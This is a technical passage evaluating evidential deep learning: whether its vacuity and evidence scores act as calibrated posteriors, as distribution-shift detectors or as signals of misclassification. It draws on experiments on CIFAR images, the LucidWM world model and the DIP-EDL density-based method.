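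This does not make an ECE of 26.4% acceptable. Pandey and colleagues found that both kinds of network had similar ECEs at most settings and became more underconfident as the penalty grew, a problem they leave for future work.

### Retraining on more data

The sample-size test checks the uncertainty directly. The developer draws training subsets of increasing size from one source, trains a new network on each with the same settings, and measures the average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set. If the uncertainty is a calibrated posterior, this average should fall towards zero as the subsets grow.

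Shen and colleagues ran this test on image data, using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Test accuracy rose as the training subsets grew, so the networks were learning from the extra examples. As the fixed optimum of the loss predicts, their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. A synthetic problem with two-dimensional inputs gave a similar result.

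Uncertainty that stays constant as the training set grows can still be low. With ten classes and the default λ in these experiments, the vacuity at the optimum is 0.001. That would look oddly low after fifty training examples but not after a million, so the smallest subsets are the most informative part of the test.

If uncertainty does fall, the developer should check whether longer training is the cause. Networks often train for a fixed number of passes through their data, so ten times as many examples means ten times as many weight updates. The network with more data may get closer to its target evidence only because it trained longer. Repeating the test with a fixed number of updates would show whether the extra data or the extra training lowered the uncertainty.

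The content of the additional data matters too. An evidential safety critic for a robot, described in a later section, became less uncertain as its training data covered more situations. That counts in the critic's favour, but a distribution-shift detector would behave the same way, because the new data included situations that had been unfamiliar. To distinguish a calibrated posterior from a shift detector, the developer has to add more examples of the kinds of input already in the training data.

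Shen and colleagues report success with a different method, bootstrap distillation. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training set, and then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of the 100 predictions. They present the method as a remedy for uncertainty that doesn't vanish with more data, so their favourable result is about how uncertainty changes as data grows.

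The size of the uncertainty could still be wrong. For a model that just predicts the average of its training labels, the variance across random 80% subsets is only a quarter of the variance across entirely new data sets, because the subsets share most of their examples. The subset variance still shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, so the method would pass the sample-size test while understating the variance by a factor of four. Neural networks also vary with their random starting weights, so their factor may be different.

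A test that needs less computation keeps the data fixed and changes λ, which takes only two training runs. Shen and colleagues found that the aleatoric uncertainty of their trained networks changed with λ, although the noise in the data did not. So the dependence on λ that the formula predicts also appears in real training. If the average vacuity of familiar inputs changes substantially when λ is halved, a fixed vacuity threshold is meaningful only for a particular λ. Even if vacuity stays about the same, it could still depend on other settings, such as the length of training.

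### Comparing with networks trained on fresh data

The tests so far show whether uncertainty moves in the right direction, but not whether its amount is correct. Jürgens and colleagues approximated their reference distribution in a simulation to get a correct amount for comparison.

In their classification experiment, each input is a number x between 0 and 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back again. The curve is simple, but the labels are noisy enough that a network needs many examples to learn it precisely. The test has four steps:

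1. Draw 100 training sets of the same size.
2. Train a small ordinary network on each one.
3. At each x, collect the 100 predicted probabilities. Their spread approximates the reference distribution.
4. Train an evidential network with the same hidden layers on one training set, and compare its distribution with the reference at each x.

They did this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and compared the distributions for x between 0 and 1. Half of that range contained no training data.

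When trained with the loss that scores each probability and then averages the scores, the evidential network without a prior term gave an extremely narrow distribution. With λ = 0.01, its 95% intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference at various sample sizes, especially where there were no training data. The fixed target explains part of this difference. Where the true probability is 0.7, the optimal output with λ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.045 at every sample size.

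Tuning λ did not clearly bring the uncertainty closer to the reference distribution. Jürgens and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.5 and measured the Wasserstein distance to the reference, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance stayed relatively high both with and without nearby training data, even when λ changed by orders of magnitude.

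The loss that averages first and scores afterwards gave wider intervals in the run shown, but these also differed substantially from the reference. The evidence under this loss varies so much between runs that even a close match in one run would have meant little.

They repeated the comparison for regression, where the network had to learn the curve x³ from noisy observations. The evidential network's mean prediction was very close to the reference mean, but its epistemic uncertainty was not close to the reference's, a problem that a developer would have missed by evaluating only the predictions.

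A match between an evidential network and the reference would be much stronger evidence than a low ECE, because the comparison covers the whole distribution at every input. But Jürgens and colleagues don't regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser of the ordinary networks. If all 100 networks are too simple to fit the curve, they will all give the same wrong answer, and the reference will be narrow where the error is large.

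A genuine Bayesian posterior could also differ from the reference, because it depends on a prior. This matters most for x above 0.5, where the ordinary networks had no data and their predictions depend heavily on how their architecture extends the curve. A sensible posterior might well be wider there. The mismatch below 0.5, where the networks had data, is stronger evidence against interpreting evidential uncertainty as a posterior.

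The main practical difficulty is that a developer with one real data set can't draw 100 new ones. Resampling the available data is the closest substitute, but the size of the spread depends on the resampling method, as the 80% subsets show.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can we trust our models?* proposes a test that needs only ordinary labelled test data. It applies to binary classification, where the model gives a distribution over the probability of class 1. The test groups inputs that receive the same distribution, whereas ECE groups them by a single predicted probability. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group with the same distribution, the share of class 1 labels equals the distribution's mean.

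The paper also states the condition in terms of spread. Draw one probability at random from the distribution and take its squared distance from the group's actual share of class 1 labels. In an epistemically calibrated model, the average squared distance equals the variance of the distribution. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average gap between these two quantities:

EECE = sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |average squared distance − average variance|

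Here are two outputs with a mean of 0.75, each with two possible shares of class 1 labels.

| Output | Variance | Share of class 1 labels | Average squared distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.0375 | 75% | 0.0375 | 0 |
| (30, 10) | 0.0046 | 75% | 0.0046 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.0375 | 55% | 0.0775 | 0.04 |
| (30, 10) | 0.0046 | 55% | 0.0446 | 0.04 |

The gap does not depend on the variance, and a line from the paper's own proof explains why:

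average squared distance = (share − mean)² + variance

Subtracting the variance leaves (share − mean)², the squared error of the mean. The grouping is stricter than ECE's because a model has to get the mean right separately for wide and narrow distributions. But the test doesn't check whether the spread has the right size, although its name and formula suggest that it does.

For example, suppose a network outputs (30, 10) for a large group of inputs. Half of them have a true class 1 probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.95. Overall, 75% of the labels are class 1, so the network passes with a gap of zero. But every true probability is 0.20 away from the mean, which gives a squared error of 0.04, almost nine times the stated variance of 0.0046. An output of (3, 1) for the same inputs would have about the right variance, and it would also pass with a gap of zero.

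To test the size of the spread, the developer has to compare the mean with the true probability of each input, which is possible with synthetic data. With real data, two independent labels per input would be enough to estimate the average squared error. In the example, both labels are class 1 for 60.25% of the inputs, compared with 56.25% if every input had a true probability of 0.75. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the true probabilities, which can't be estimated from one label per input.

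*Can we trust our models?* tested no evidential neural networks. The only method with a similar name is an evidential nearest-neighbour classifier from 1995, one of three methods included only as illustrations. The other six fit the definition better because each produces a set of predictions whose variance serves as the epistemic uncertainty. The table gives their EECE on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset that the experiment turned into ten binary tasks of one class against the rest.

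| Method | EECE on the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Bayesian neural network (Laplace approximation) | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.00 on nine tasks, 0.24 on one |

Bayesian logistic regression has the second-worst average of the six because of a single task, separating trucks from everything else. The paper attributes the method's poor result to its straight decision boundaries, which don't suit complex data. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the error is near zero on the other nine tasks. On a synthetic problem with two Gaussian clusters, where a straight boundary is correct, the method was almost perfectly calibrated.

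These results are favourable for ensembles and dropout, but they support only the mean prediction within groups of similar distributions. The errors also look small because EECE is based on a squared quantity. If the bins were fine enough to remove other errors, an EECE of 0.01 would correspond to a typical error of ten percentage points in the mean.

The EECE formula averages each ensemble member's predictions over a bin before squaring. An evidential network has no members, so a developer applying the metric to one would have to draw probabilities from its distribution for each input. If the draws are independent, their random variation partly cancels when averaged over a bin, and the formula would then give an error even for a perfectly calibrated network. Using the same percentiles of every distribution instead would avoid this.

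The effect may explain a strange result for one of the illustrative methods, which used random draws. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was at least 99% and its ECE was 0.01, but its EECE was 0.14, which is far too high for errors in the mean to explain.

### Using the spread to predict errors

Theorem 2 of *Can we trust our models?* states that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the label beyond the mean. This follows from the definition, which requires the share of class 1 labels to equal the mean for every distribution. Two distributions with the same mean must therefore have the same share, whatever their variances. If the outputs (3, 1) and (30, 10) are both calibrated, predicting class 1 is wrong 25% of the time in either case.

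For catching mistakes on familiar inputs, vacuity can improve on the predicted probability only if the model is not epistemically calibrated. A developer can check this by taking test inputs with a predicted probability of about 0.75, splitting them at the median vacuity and comparing the error rates. Suppose the high-vacuity half is wrong 40% of the time and the low-vacuity half 10%. Vacuity is then useful, but only because 0.75 is too high for the first half and too low for the second. Correcting the predicted probabilities to 0.60 and 0.90 would make them carry the same information. If both halves are wrong 25% of the time, vacuity adds nothing for these inputs, and a threshold on the predicted probability is enough.

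Vacuity can still correlate with errors in a calibrated model, because low evidence pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities. For instance, Dirichlet parameters of (2, 1) give class 1 a probability of 0.67, while (11, 1) gives it 0.92. The low-evidence prediction will be wrong more often, but the probabilities already reflect that. A fair test of vacuity therefore needs the predicted probability as its baseline.

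Pandey and colleagues found that their network was right on 76.0% of all its CIFAR-100 predictions and 99.4% of the fifth it was most confident in. This is good evidence that the network's confidence ranks correct answers above mistakes, but it can do that without being calibrated. They also compared evidential networks with each other, so their results don't show whether vacuity would do this better than the same network's predicted probability.

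If the posterior reading holds, the theorem also affects how a developer should set a threshold. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a human. The system should then defer whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%, and in a calibrated model the predicted probability alone determines that chance. Knowing that the vacuity is 0.25 would not change the decision.

The spread matters when many decisions depend on the same unknown probability. If 1,000 cases share one true probability of class 1 and a system predicts class 1 for all of them, both (3, 1) and (30, 10) imply 250 expected errors, but the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 194 for (3, 1) and 69 for (30, 10). The spread also matters for choosing which examples to label, because one more class 1 label would move the mean of (3, 1) from 0.75 to 0.80 but the mean of (30, 10) only to 0.756.

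Theorem 2 applies only to the population on which the model is calibrated. In a new environment the predicted probabilities may be wrong, and they may be most wrong for inputs with high vacuity. Vacuity could then help detect errors that the predicted probability does not reveal, even if it added no information on familiar inputs.

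## Testing whether the uncertainty detects shifted inputs

Vacuity can reveal errors in a new environment only if it is higher there than on familiar inputs. In experiments on small photographs, it often was, and sometimes it separated new inputs from familiar ones with near-perfect AUROC. But the training loss doesn't guarantee this, and methods that worked on one image dataset dropped close to chance on another. Part of the signal also seems to reflect how hard an input is to classify rather than how unfamiliar it is.

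### Evidence as an energy score

A detection method that makes no claim to Bayesian uncertainty works in almost the same way as an evidential network. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from an ordinary classifier that gives each class k a raw score fₖ. They define the free energy of an input x as

E(x) = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K)

The energy keeps the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards. An input with large scores has low energy, which should indicate that the input is familiar.

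A developer can compute the energy with any trained classifier. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

loss = log loss + τ × [max(0, E(x) − m_id)² + max(0, m_ood − E(x′))²]

Here x is a training input, x′ is an OOD example that the developer supplies, and τ is a weight. The first squared term penalizes training inputs with energy above m_id, and the second penalizes OOD examples with energy below m_ood.

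Shen and colleagues match this loss to the evidential one by substituting the Dirichlet parameter αₖ for exp fₖ. The energy is then −log S, where S is the sum of the αₖ.

| | Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class k | exp fₖ / sum | αₖ / S |
| Unfamiliarity score | −log of the sum | vacuity, K/S |
| Goal on training inputs | energy at most m_id | total evidence ν, energy about −log ν |
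| Goal on OOD examples, if used | energy at least m_ood | no evidence, energy −log K |

With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the evidential loss trains the model toward an energy of about −9.2 on training inputs and −2.3 on OOD examples, if the developer supplies them.

For any one evidential network, vacuity equals K × exp(E), so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy does and has the same AUROC. The losses match less closely. Once a training input's energy is below m_id, only the log loss still affects it in the energy method, whereas the evidential loss also penalizes total evidence above ν. The developer can also choose both margins in the energy method, while λ and the number of classes fix them in an evidential network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors on plant disease images, sets the energy method's margins from the energies that an existing classifier gives to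 validation data.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the Dirichlet mathematics helps with detection. They replaced the evidential loss with the squared distance between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters the network outputs and those of the same target. The networks detected OOD images about as well as before. This is good evidence that the detector works because the outputs are large on training data, regardless of the statistical justification for them.

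The similarity doesn't refute the posterior reading by itself, since a genuine posterior would also make a reasonable energy score. It also doesn't show that evidential networks detect shifts well. Most of them train without OOD examples, so their loss has no counterpart to the m_ood term.

### Why evidence might fall on unseen inputs

When training includes no OOD examples, any drop in evidence outside the training distribution must come from how the network generalizes. One plausible explanation is that training raises evidence through features found in the training images, such as wheels or fur. An unfamiliar image activates fewer of these features, so its evidence stays closer to its level before training. But an unfamiliar image can also activate them strongly and get high evidence.

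Ordinary classifiers show a similar tendency. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that Liu and colleagues showed that training with the log loss helps lower energy on the training data. This must be a side effect of training, since adding the same constant to every score changes the energy but not the loss.

We can work out when it happens by taking one small gradient step directly on the scores of a training example. The step lowers the energy if

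p_y > p₁² + … + p_K²

where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class. Suppose the network gives the three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.66, so the energy falls if the first class is correct and rises if either of the others is. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of examples that the network already classifies correctly, and can raise the energy of those it gets wrong. Even the energy of an ordinary classifier partly reflects correctness as well as familiarity.

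Results on toy problems conflict. Shen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 points from three clusters in two dimensions. Belief Matching, which uses neither OOD examples nor a model of the input density, could not distinguish the clusters from the space around them, while methods that used one of the two could. But in the iris example of Ulmer and colleagues, an evidential network that used neither became uncertain far from the data. Whether uncertainty rises there may depend on small differences in the network or in the function that produces evidence.

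### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The more informative tests use photographs. Shen and colleagues trained six evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested each on four OOD sets of 10,000 images:

- SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs
- Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey images of clothing
- TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of many kinds of object
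- the original test images after blurring, shuffling of pixels and changes in contrast

The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100, with mutual information as the score.

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.975 / 0.715 | 0.936 / 0.746 | 0.874 / 0.714 | 0.988 / 0.648 |
| Original evidential loss (2018) | 0.962 / 0.687 | 0.903 / 0.748 | 0.863 / 0.737 | 0.987 / 0.505 |
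| Fisher-EDL | 0.913 / 0.713 | 0.869 / 0.710 | 0.861 / 0.748 | 0.951 / 0.548 |
| Posterior Networks | 0.944 / 0.759 | 0.898 / 0.708 | 0.863 / 0.644 | 0.968 / 0.579 |
| Prior networks, with OOD data | 0.726 / 0.748 | 0.798 / 0.731 | 0.740 / 0.616 | 0.776 / 0.729 |
| Natural Posterior Networks | 0.178 / 0.564 | 0.210 / 0.416 | 0.263 / 0.435 | 0.149 / 0.532 |

The CIFAR-10 results are good support for reading evidential uncertainty as a distribution-shift detector. Belief Matching has the highest AUROC on all four sets, although it saw no OOD examples in training, and the original loss scores nearly as high. So Belief Matching's failure in two dimensions did not carry over to photographs.

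On CIFAR-100, however, no method in the table exceeds 0.76 on any set. The original loss's score on corrupted images falls from 0.987 to 0.505, which is about chance. Blurred and shuffled photographs are clearly unfamiliar, so the detector interpretation fails for this network and this kind of shift. Averaging over the four sets would give 0.67 and hide this failure.

Prior networks did poorly on CIFAR-10 despite having OOD examples in training. For CIFAR-100, those examples came from TinyImageNet, yet the method had its lowest AUROC, 0.616, on TinyImageNet. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of inputs. Removing it improved detection on CIFAR-10. They also report that the training loss fluctuated because the goals for familiar and OOD images conflicted, so they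 chose the final network by its accuracy, which may have favoured classification over detection.

Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks estimate how densely training examples fill the network's feature space. An unfamiliar image should fall in a sparse region and get little evidence. When Shen and colleagues plotted a Posterior Network with only two features, the density estimate behaved as intended, but the network had placed OOD images in the same region as familiar ones. A density estimate cannot separate inputs that have the same features. Such overlap is more likely with two features than with the six or twelve used in the main experiments, where Posterior Networks performed similarly to the simpler methods.

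Natural Posterior Networks failed this test with an AUROC of 0.178, which means that the score usually ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. The same networks reached 0.670 with differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. A developer therefore can't assume that different scores computed from the same output will rank familiar and shifted inputs in the same order.

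The comparison covers only evidential methods, including some that learn from several models, so it doesn't show whether evidential training detects shifts better than the energy of an ordinary classifier would.

### Smaller λ, better detection

Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over the four OOD sets. Smaller values of λ always gave better detection. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the evidence target from 10 to 10,000, so they conclude that detection benefits from an extremely large target.

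Multiplying every input's evidence by 1,000 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, so a larger target can't help through scale alone. The value of λ must change the relative amounts of evidence that the network learns to give different inputs. Training toward a large target may move the evidence for familiar images much further from its starting level than the evidence for unfamiliar images.

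This is a problem for interpreting the uncertainty as a posterior, because the developer would be choosing the stated amount of knowledge to improve a detection score, although such tuning is normal for a detector. But "always" covers only four values on one training dataset. A developer who picks λ using the final test's OOD sets will also overestimate how well the detector works on new shifts.

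### A world model that outputs evidence

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can learn and plan in simulation. The model feeds each predicted state back in as the next input, so errors can build up once a simulation reaches states unlike those in the training data. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use evidence to detect when this happens.

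Their method, LucidWM, works with world models that describe a state by several categorical variables. DreamerV3, one of the four models they modified, uses 32 variables with 32 classes each. LucidWM converts the raw scores for each variable into evidence and calculates

doubt = W / (W + total evidence)

This is vacuity with a different prior. All the classes share a total prior weight W, usually 2, instead of each having a weight of 1. LucidWM then averages the doubt over the variables.

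#### What fixes the total evidence

The loss that trains the predictions depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. Like the classification losses that score the mean, it leaves the total evidence free within a range, which Wen and colleagues work out. In their example, a variable has three classes, W = 2, and the evidence is (6, 2, 0). The prediction is (0.67, 0.27, 0.07) and the doubt is 0.2. Doubling the Dirichlet parameters lowers the doubt to 0.1 but leaves the prediction and the fit unchanged.

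The doubt can't go above 0.2 without changing the prediction, because the evidence for the third class is already zero. In general, the same prediction allows any doubt up to K times the smallest predicted probability, so a regularizer is needed to select one. Wen and colleagues use the KL divergence from the no-evidence state, which grows with the total evidence when the prediction stays the same. Minimizing it therefore selects the highest possible doubt.

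This removes the ambiguity but weakens the case for reading the doubt as a posterior. At the optimum, the doubt equals K times the smallest predicted probability, so the prediction alone determines it. If all outcomes of a familiar action are equally likely, the doubt is 1, however often the agent has taken that action. Wen and colleagues note this special case in a proof.

They also prove that the doubt is 1 for any action the agent has never taken in a given scene. But the proof treats each combination of scene and action separately and applies the regularizer once to each, including those missing from the data. A real network uses the same weights for all combinations and learns from transitions that occurred. As with image classifiers, only experiments can show whether its evidence falls for combinations it hasn't seen.

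#### Detecting a new room

In the first experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the world models in a first-person maze with one room sealed off. They then opened the room and measured how well each score ranked frames from it above familiar ones. Across their two main tests, they compared LucidWM with seventeen other readouts, eleven in each test. The table shows AUROC averaged over five training runs, each with a different random seed.

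| World model | LucidWM | Best competitor | Separate evidential head | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

LucidWM came first on all four models. Many competing methods scored below 0.5, which means they rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the room's familiar walls, which produced confident predictions although the layout was new.

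An evidential output alone was not enough. The separate evidential head, a small network trained on the fixed features of an unmodified world model, had scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.85. LucidWM trains the whole world model with evidence and also changes how it combines predictions with new observations, so its advantage could come from either change or both.

#### Corrupting the actions

In the second experiment, Wen and colleagues started simulations from real states and replaced the agent's actions with random ones. They divided the average score under random actions by the average under the true actions, so a ratio of 1 means the replacement did not change the average score. LucidWM had the highest ratio in all 16 combinations of world model and task, ranging from 1.15 for R2-Dreamer in the game Crafter to 5.62 for OC-STORM controlling a simulated walker.

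This shows that the uncertainty rises, but the ratio is a flawed way to compare it with other scores. Squaring a score would turn a ratio of 2 into 4 without improving detection. A score with a large constant part would have a ratio near 1 even if it separated the two conditions perfectly. AUROC would have avoided both problems because it depends only on how the score ranks the inputs.

#### Twenty alarms before twenty falls

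In a test on the cheetah, a simulated running robot, the uncertainty crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls, by a median of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions raised no alarms.

Wen and colleagues set a separate alarm threshold for each score, using familiar frames from the same run. In a related maze experiment, the threshold was the 99th percentile of the score on familiar frames, but they don't state a percentile for the falls. Each threshold was therefore specific to one network in one environment, so the result supports using uncertainty to rank inputs but doesn't show that a particular value has a fixed meaning.

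If the threshold was also at the 99th percentile, chance can't explain the 20 alarms. If frames were independent, at least one of the eight frames before a fall would exceed the threshold about 8% of the time. But the result doesn't include a count of alarms that weren't followed by a fall. At that percentile, about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary frames would exceed the threshold, so the share of alarms followed by a fall could still be low.

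The maze experiments come closer to measuring false alarms. Wen and colleagues let the agent turn back when its uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. On two altered maps, 143 of the 145 interventions happened inside a changed room. In another test, they varied the threshold and how long the uncertainty had to stay above it. The uncertainty triggered an alarm in a repainted room under all 28 combinations, compared with four when the same formula was applied to the unmodified model. The alarms are therefore unlikely to have depended on a lucky choice of threshold.

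### Evidence may follow mistakes instead

In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) argue for a third reading, that the amount of evidence is low where the network tends to misclassify inputs, whether or not those inputs are new. They trained evidential networks on images and text and compared the evidence with recall, the share of a class's examples that the network classifies correctly.

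Evidence also differed between classes. With language models, simple classifiers given only the total evidence could identify an input's class about as accurately as the full network. This would be strange if the uncertainty were a shift detector, since every class in the training data should be familiar. If one class normally gets much less evidence than another, a single threshold will also produce most of its false alarms on that class.

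Davies and colleagues blame the regularizer. The form they used removes the evidence for the correct class and penalizes the rest, so the penalty is large when the network assigns evidence to a wrong class, which happens most where classes overlap. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler form that penalizes all evidence, and find that the optimal total evidence is the same for clear and ambiguous inputs.

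The difference is large. Here is the best output for one input in a two-class problem, using the log loss and the regularizer that Davies and colleagues used, with the regularizer at its full weight of 1.

| True probability of the likelier class | Total evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 48.5 | 0.04 |

When both classes are equally likely, giving no evidence minimizes both the log loss and the penalty. The calculation does not depend on the number of training examples. At this optimum, a vacuity of 0.80 on a familiar input means only that its label is hard to predict.

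The squared-distance loss that Shen and colleagues tried as a replacement has a similar property. With ten classes and ν = 10,000, its optimal Dirichlet parameters sum to 10,010 when an input's label is certain, but to only about 208 when two classes are equally likely. Yet networks trained with it detected OOD images about as well as the others. A network can therefore respond to both novelty and ambiguity.

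Davies and colleagues found little or no link between evidence and class in prior networks or in EDL-GEN, a related method that generates its own OOD examples. They conclude that training on OOD examples ties the evidence more closely to novelty. This is plausible, but the CIFAR results show that such training doesn't guarantee good detection. Comparing evidence with recall on familiar classes can't show that the evidence ignores novelty, because none of the inputs are novel.

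LucidWM provides some evidence that its doubt responds to unfamiliar inputs and some that it responds to difficulty. In the new room, the unmodified models' one-step prediction error was usually lower than in the rest of the maze, while LucidWM's doubt was higher. So the doubt was not just tracking errors, although the errors came from different models and plain walls may be easy to draw. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues compared simulations with actual outcomes as training progressed. The doubt always stayed highest at a distant step where the motion had become chaotic and further training couldn't make the prediction right, which looks more like a response to difficulty. The cheetah's falls don't help distinguish the two explanations, because a fall is probably both rarer and harder to predict than normal running.

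#### An experiment to separate the readings

A direct test would compare two groups of inputs:

- unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly
- familiar inputs that it gets wrong

For the first group, the developer can change the style, lighting or background of test images without changing their labels. Images from new classes won't work, because the network can't classify them correctly. The developer then calculates the AUROC of vacuity, with the unfamiliar inputs as the positive class. The AUROC will be above 0.5 if vacuity mainly follows novelty and below 0.5 if it mainly follows mistakes.

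The two groups will also differ in predicted probability, so the developer should repeat the comparison among inputs with similar predictions.

A second test is to randomly relabel 30% of one class as another and retrain the network. The images are as familiar as before, but their labels are harder to predict. In the two-class calculation, the total evidence for these images falls to 0.5 with the regularizer that Davies and colleagues used, but stays at ν if the regularizer penalizes all evidence. A large drop in evidence in a real network would show that its vacuity does not measure novelty alone.

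### Running a fair detection test

A fair test compares the evidential model with ordinary classifiers trained with the same architecture and data. The developer should compute two scores from the ordinary classifiers: one minus the highest softmax probability, and the energy. The energy takes little extra work to compute, since *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* substitutes it for the softmax score without retraining. If vacuity doesn't beat both scores, the evidential loss hasn't improved detection, and the developer can keep the simpler classifier.

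The test should cover shifts at different distances from the training data. For CIFAR-10, house numbers are far from the training images, while the objects in TinyImageNet are much closer. Belief Matching reached 0.975 on the first and 0.874 on the second, and near shifts may be the hardest to detect in deployment. Testing mild and severe versions of the same corruption also shows the developer how large a shift must be to change the score. Each shift needs its own AUROC. The number of classes should stay the same between the familiar and shifted sets, because vacuity depends on it directly.

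Every method needs several training runs with different seeds, because AUROC can vary widely between runs. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Posterior Networks had an average AUROC of 0.579 with a standard deviation of 0.116 over five runs. A developer who trained only one network could easily have got 0.46 and concluded that the method fails, or 0.70 and concluded that it works moderately well. Testing on more images wouldn't help much, because the variation comes from training, and 10,000 images per set already make the AUROC of a single network precise.

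The developer should fix λ, the choice of score and the stopping point before looking at the final OOD sets. If these choices require OOD examples, the examples should come from kinds of shift that are not in the final sets. If a detector is tuned and tested on blurred images, the result shows only that it can recognise blur.

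## Changing the model so that its uncertainty depends on the data

If vacuity fails these tests, tuning λ won't make it measure how much data supports a prediction, so the developer has to change where the evidence comes from. One option is to estimate how many training examples lie near the input and use that number as the evidence. Another is to train many networks and teach one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. Both make the evidence grow with the training set, though getting the amount of evidence right is harder. Methods that adapt a trained classifier or add parts to an evidential network take less compute, but they mainly improve distribution-shift detection.

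### Counting nearby training examples

Carlotti and colleagues propose a model called DIP-EDL, short for density-informed pseudo-count evidential deep learning. It replaces the target strength with a product of three factors:

evidence for class k = n × density at x × predicted probability of class k

n is the number of training examples, and the density is high where training inputs are common. A small neighbourhood of volume V around x should contain about n × density × V training examples, and the share of them with label k should be close to the probability of class k. The formula sets V to 1 and uses this expected count as the evidence.

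Suppose a classifier gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.9 everywhere. The table shows what DIP-EDL would output in three regions when the training set doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 examples and the density estimates stay the same.

| Region | Density | Total evidence | Vacuity | Final probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.1 | 1,000 → 2,000 | 0.0099 → 0.0050 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
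| Sparse | 0.001 | 10 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Empty | 0.00001 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.11 → 0.12 |

The model behaves as a posterior based on counts should. Doubling the data halves the vacuity in the crowded region and barely changes it in the empty one. The final prediction in the empty region is close to one in ten, even though the classifier is 90% confident there.

The density estimator and the classifier train separately, so the developer can use any classifier, including a random forest.

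#### What the concentration theorem guarantees

Carlotti and colleagues prove that as the sample size n grows, the Dirichlet distribution at a training input concentrates on the true class probabilities (their Theorem 3.2). The theorem assumes that the density estimate and the classifier both converge to the truth. They leave guarantees for finite samples to future work.

Concentration is a weaker property than calibration. If the density estimator converged to ten times the true density, the distribution would still concentrate on the right point, but for large n its variance would be about a tenth of what the true density would give. DIP-EDL multiplies the evidence by n, so it passes the sample-size test almost by construction, and passing doesn't show that the amount of evidence is right.

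Even a perfect density estimate would leave out two things that matter for a posterior. The first is how much the class probabilities vary between inputs. If they hardly change across a wide region, distant examples are informative too, and the local count underestimates the evidence. The second is the classifier's quality, so a badly trained classifier gets as much evidence as a good one at the same input.

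#### The scale is still a choice

Setting the volume to 1 implicitly chooses units. If a developer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the density of the same 784-pixel image falls by a factor of 255⁷⁸⁴.

Raw densities of images can also be so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Carlotti and colleagues avoid this by standardising the log density: they subtract its average over the training set and divide by its standard deviation. After exponentiation, a typical training image has a "density" of about 1 and total evidence of about n, the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, where n is 40,000, the image's vacuity is about 0.00025. A Bayesian would need 40,000 labels for that one image to reach the same value. The evidence is about as large as the whole training set, so it can't be a count of similar images.

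Carlotti and colleagues tested how much the scale matters by multiplying the evidence by constants from 0.1 to 10. For unfamiliar images, they compute the Brier score against equal probabilities for all ten classes, so lower is again better. These are results for a model trained on CIFAR-10:

| Multiplier | AUROC, house numbers | Brier score, familiar images | Brier score, CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
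| 0.1 | 0.963 | 0.115 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.100 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 0.963 | 0.092 | 0.419 |

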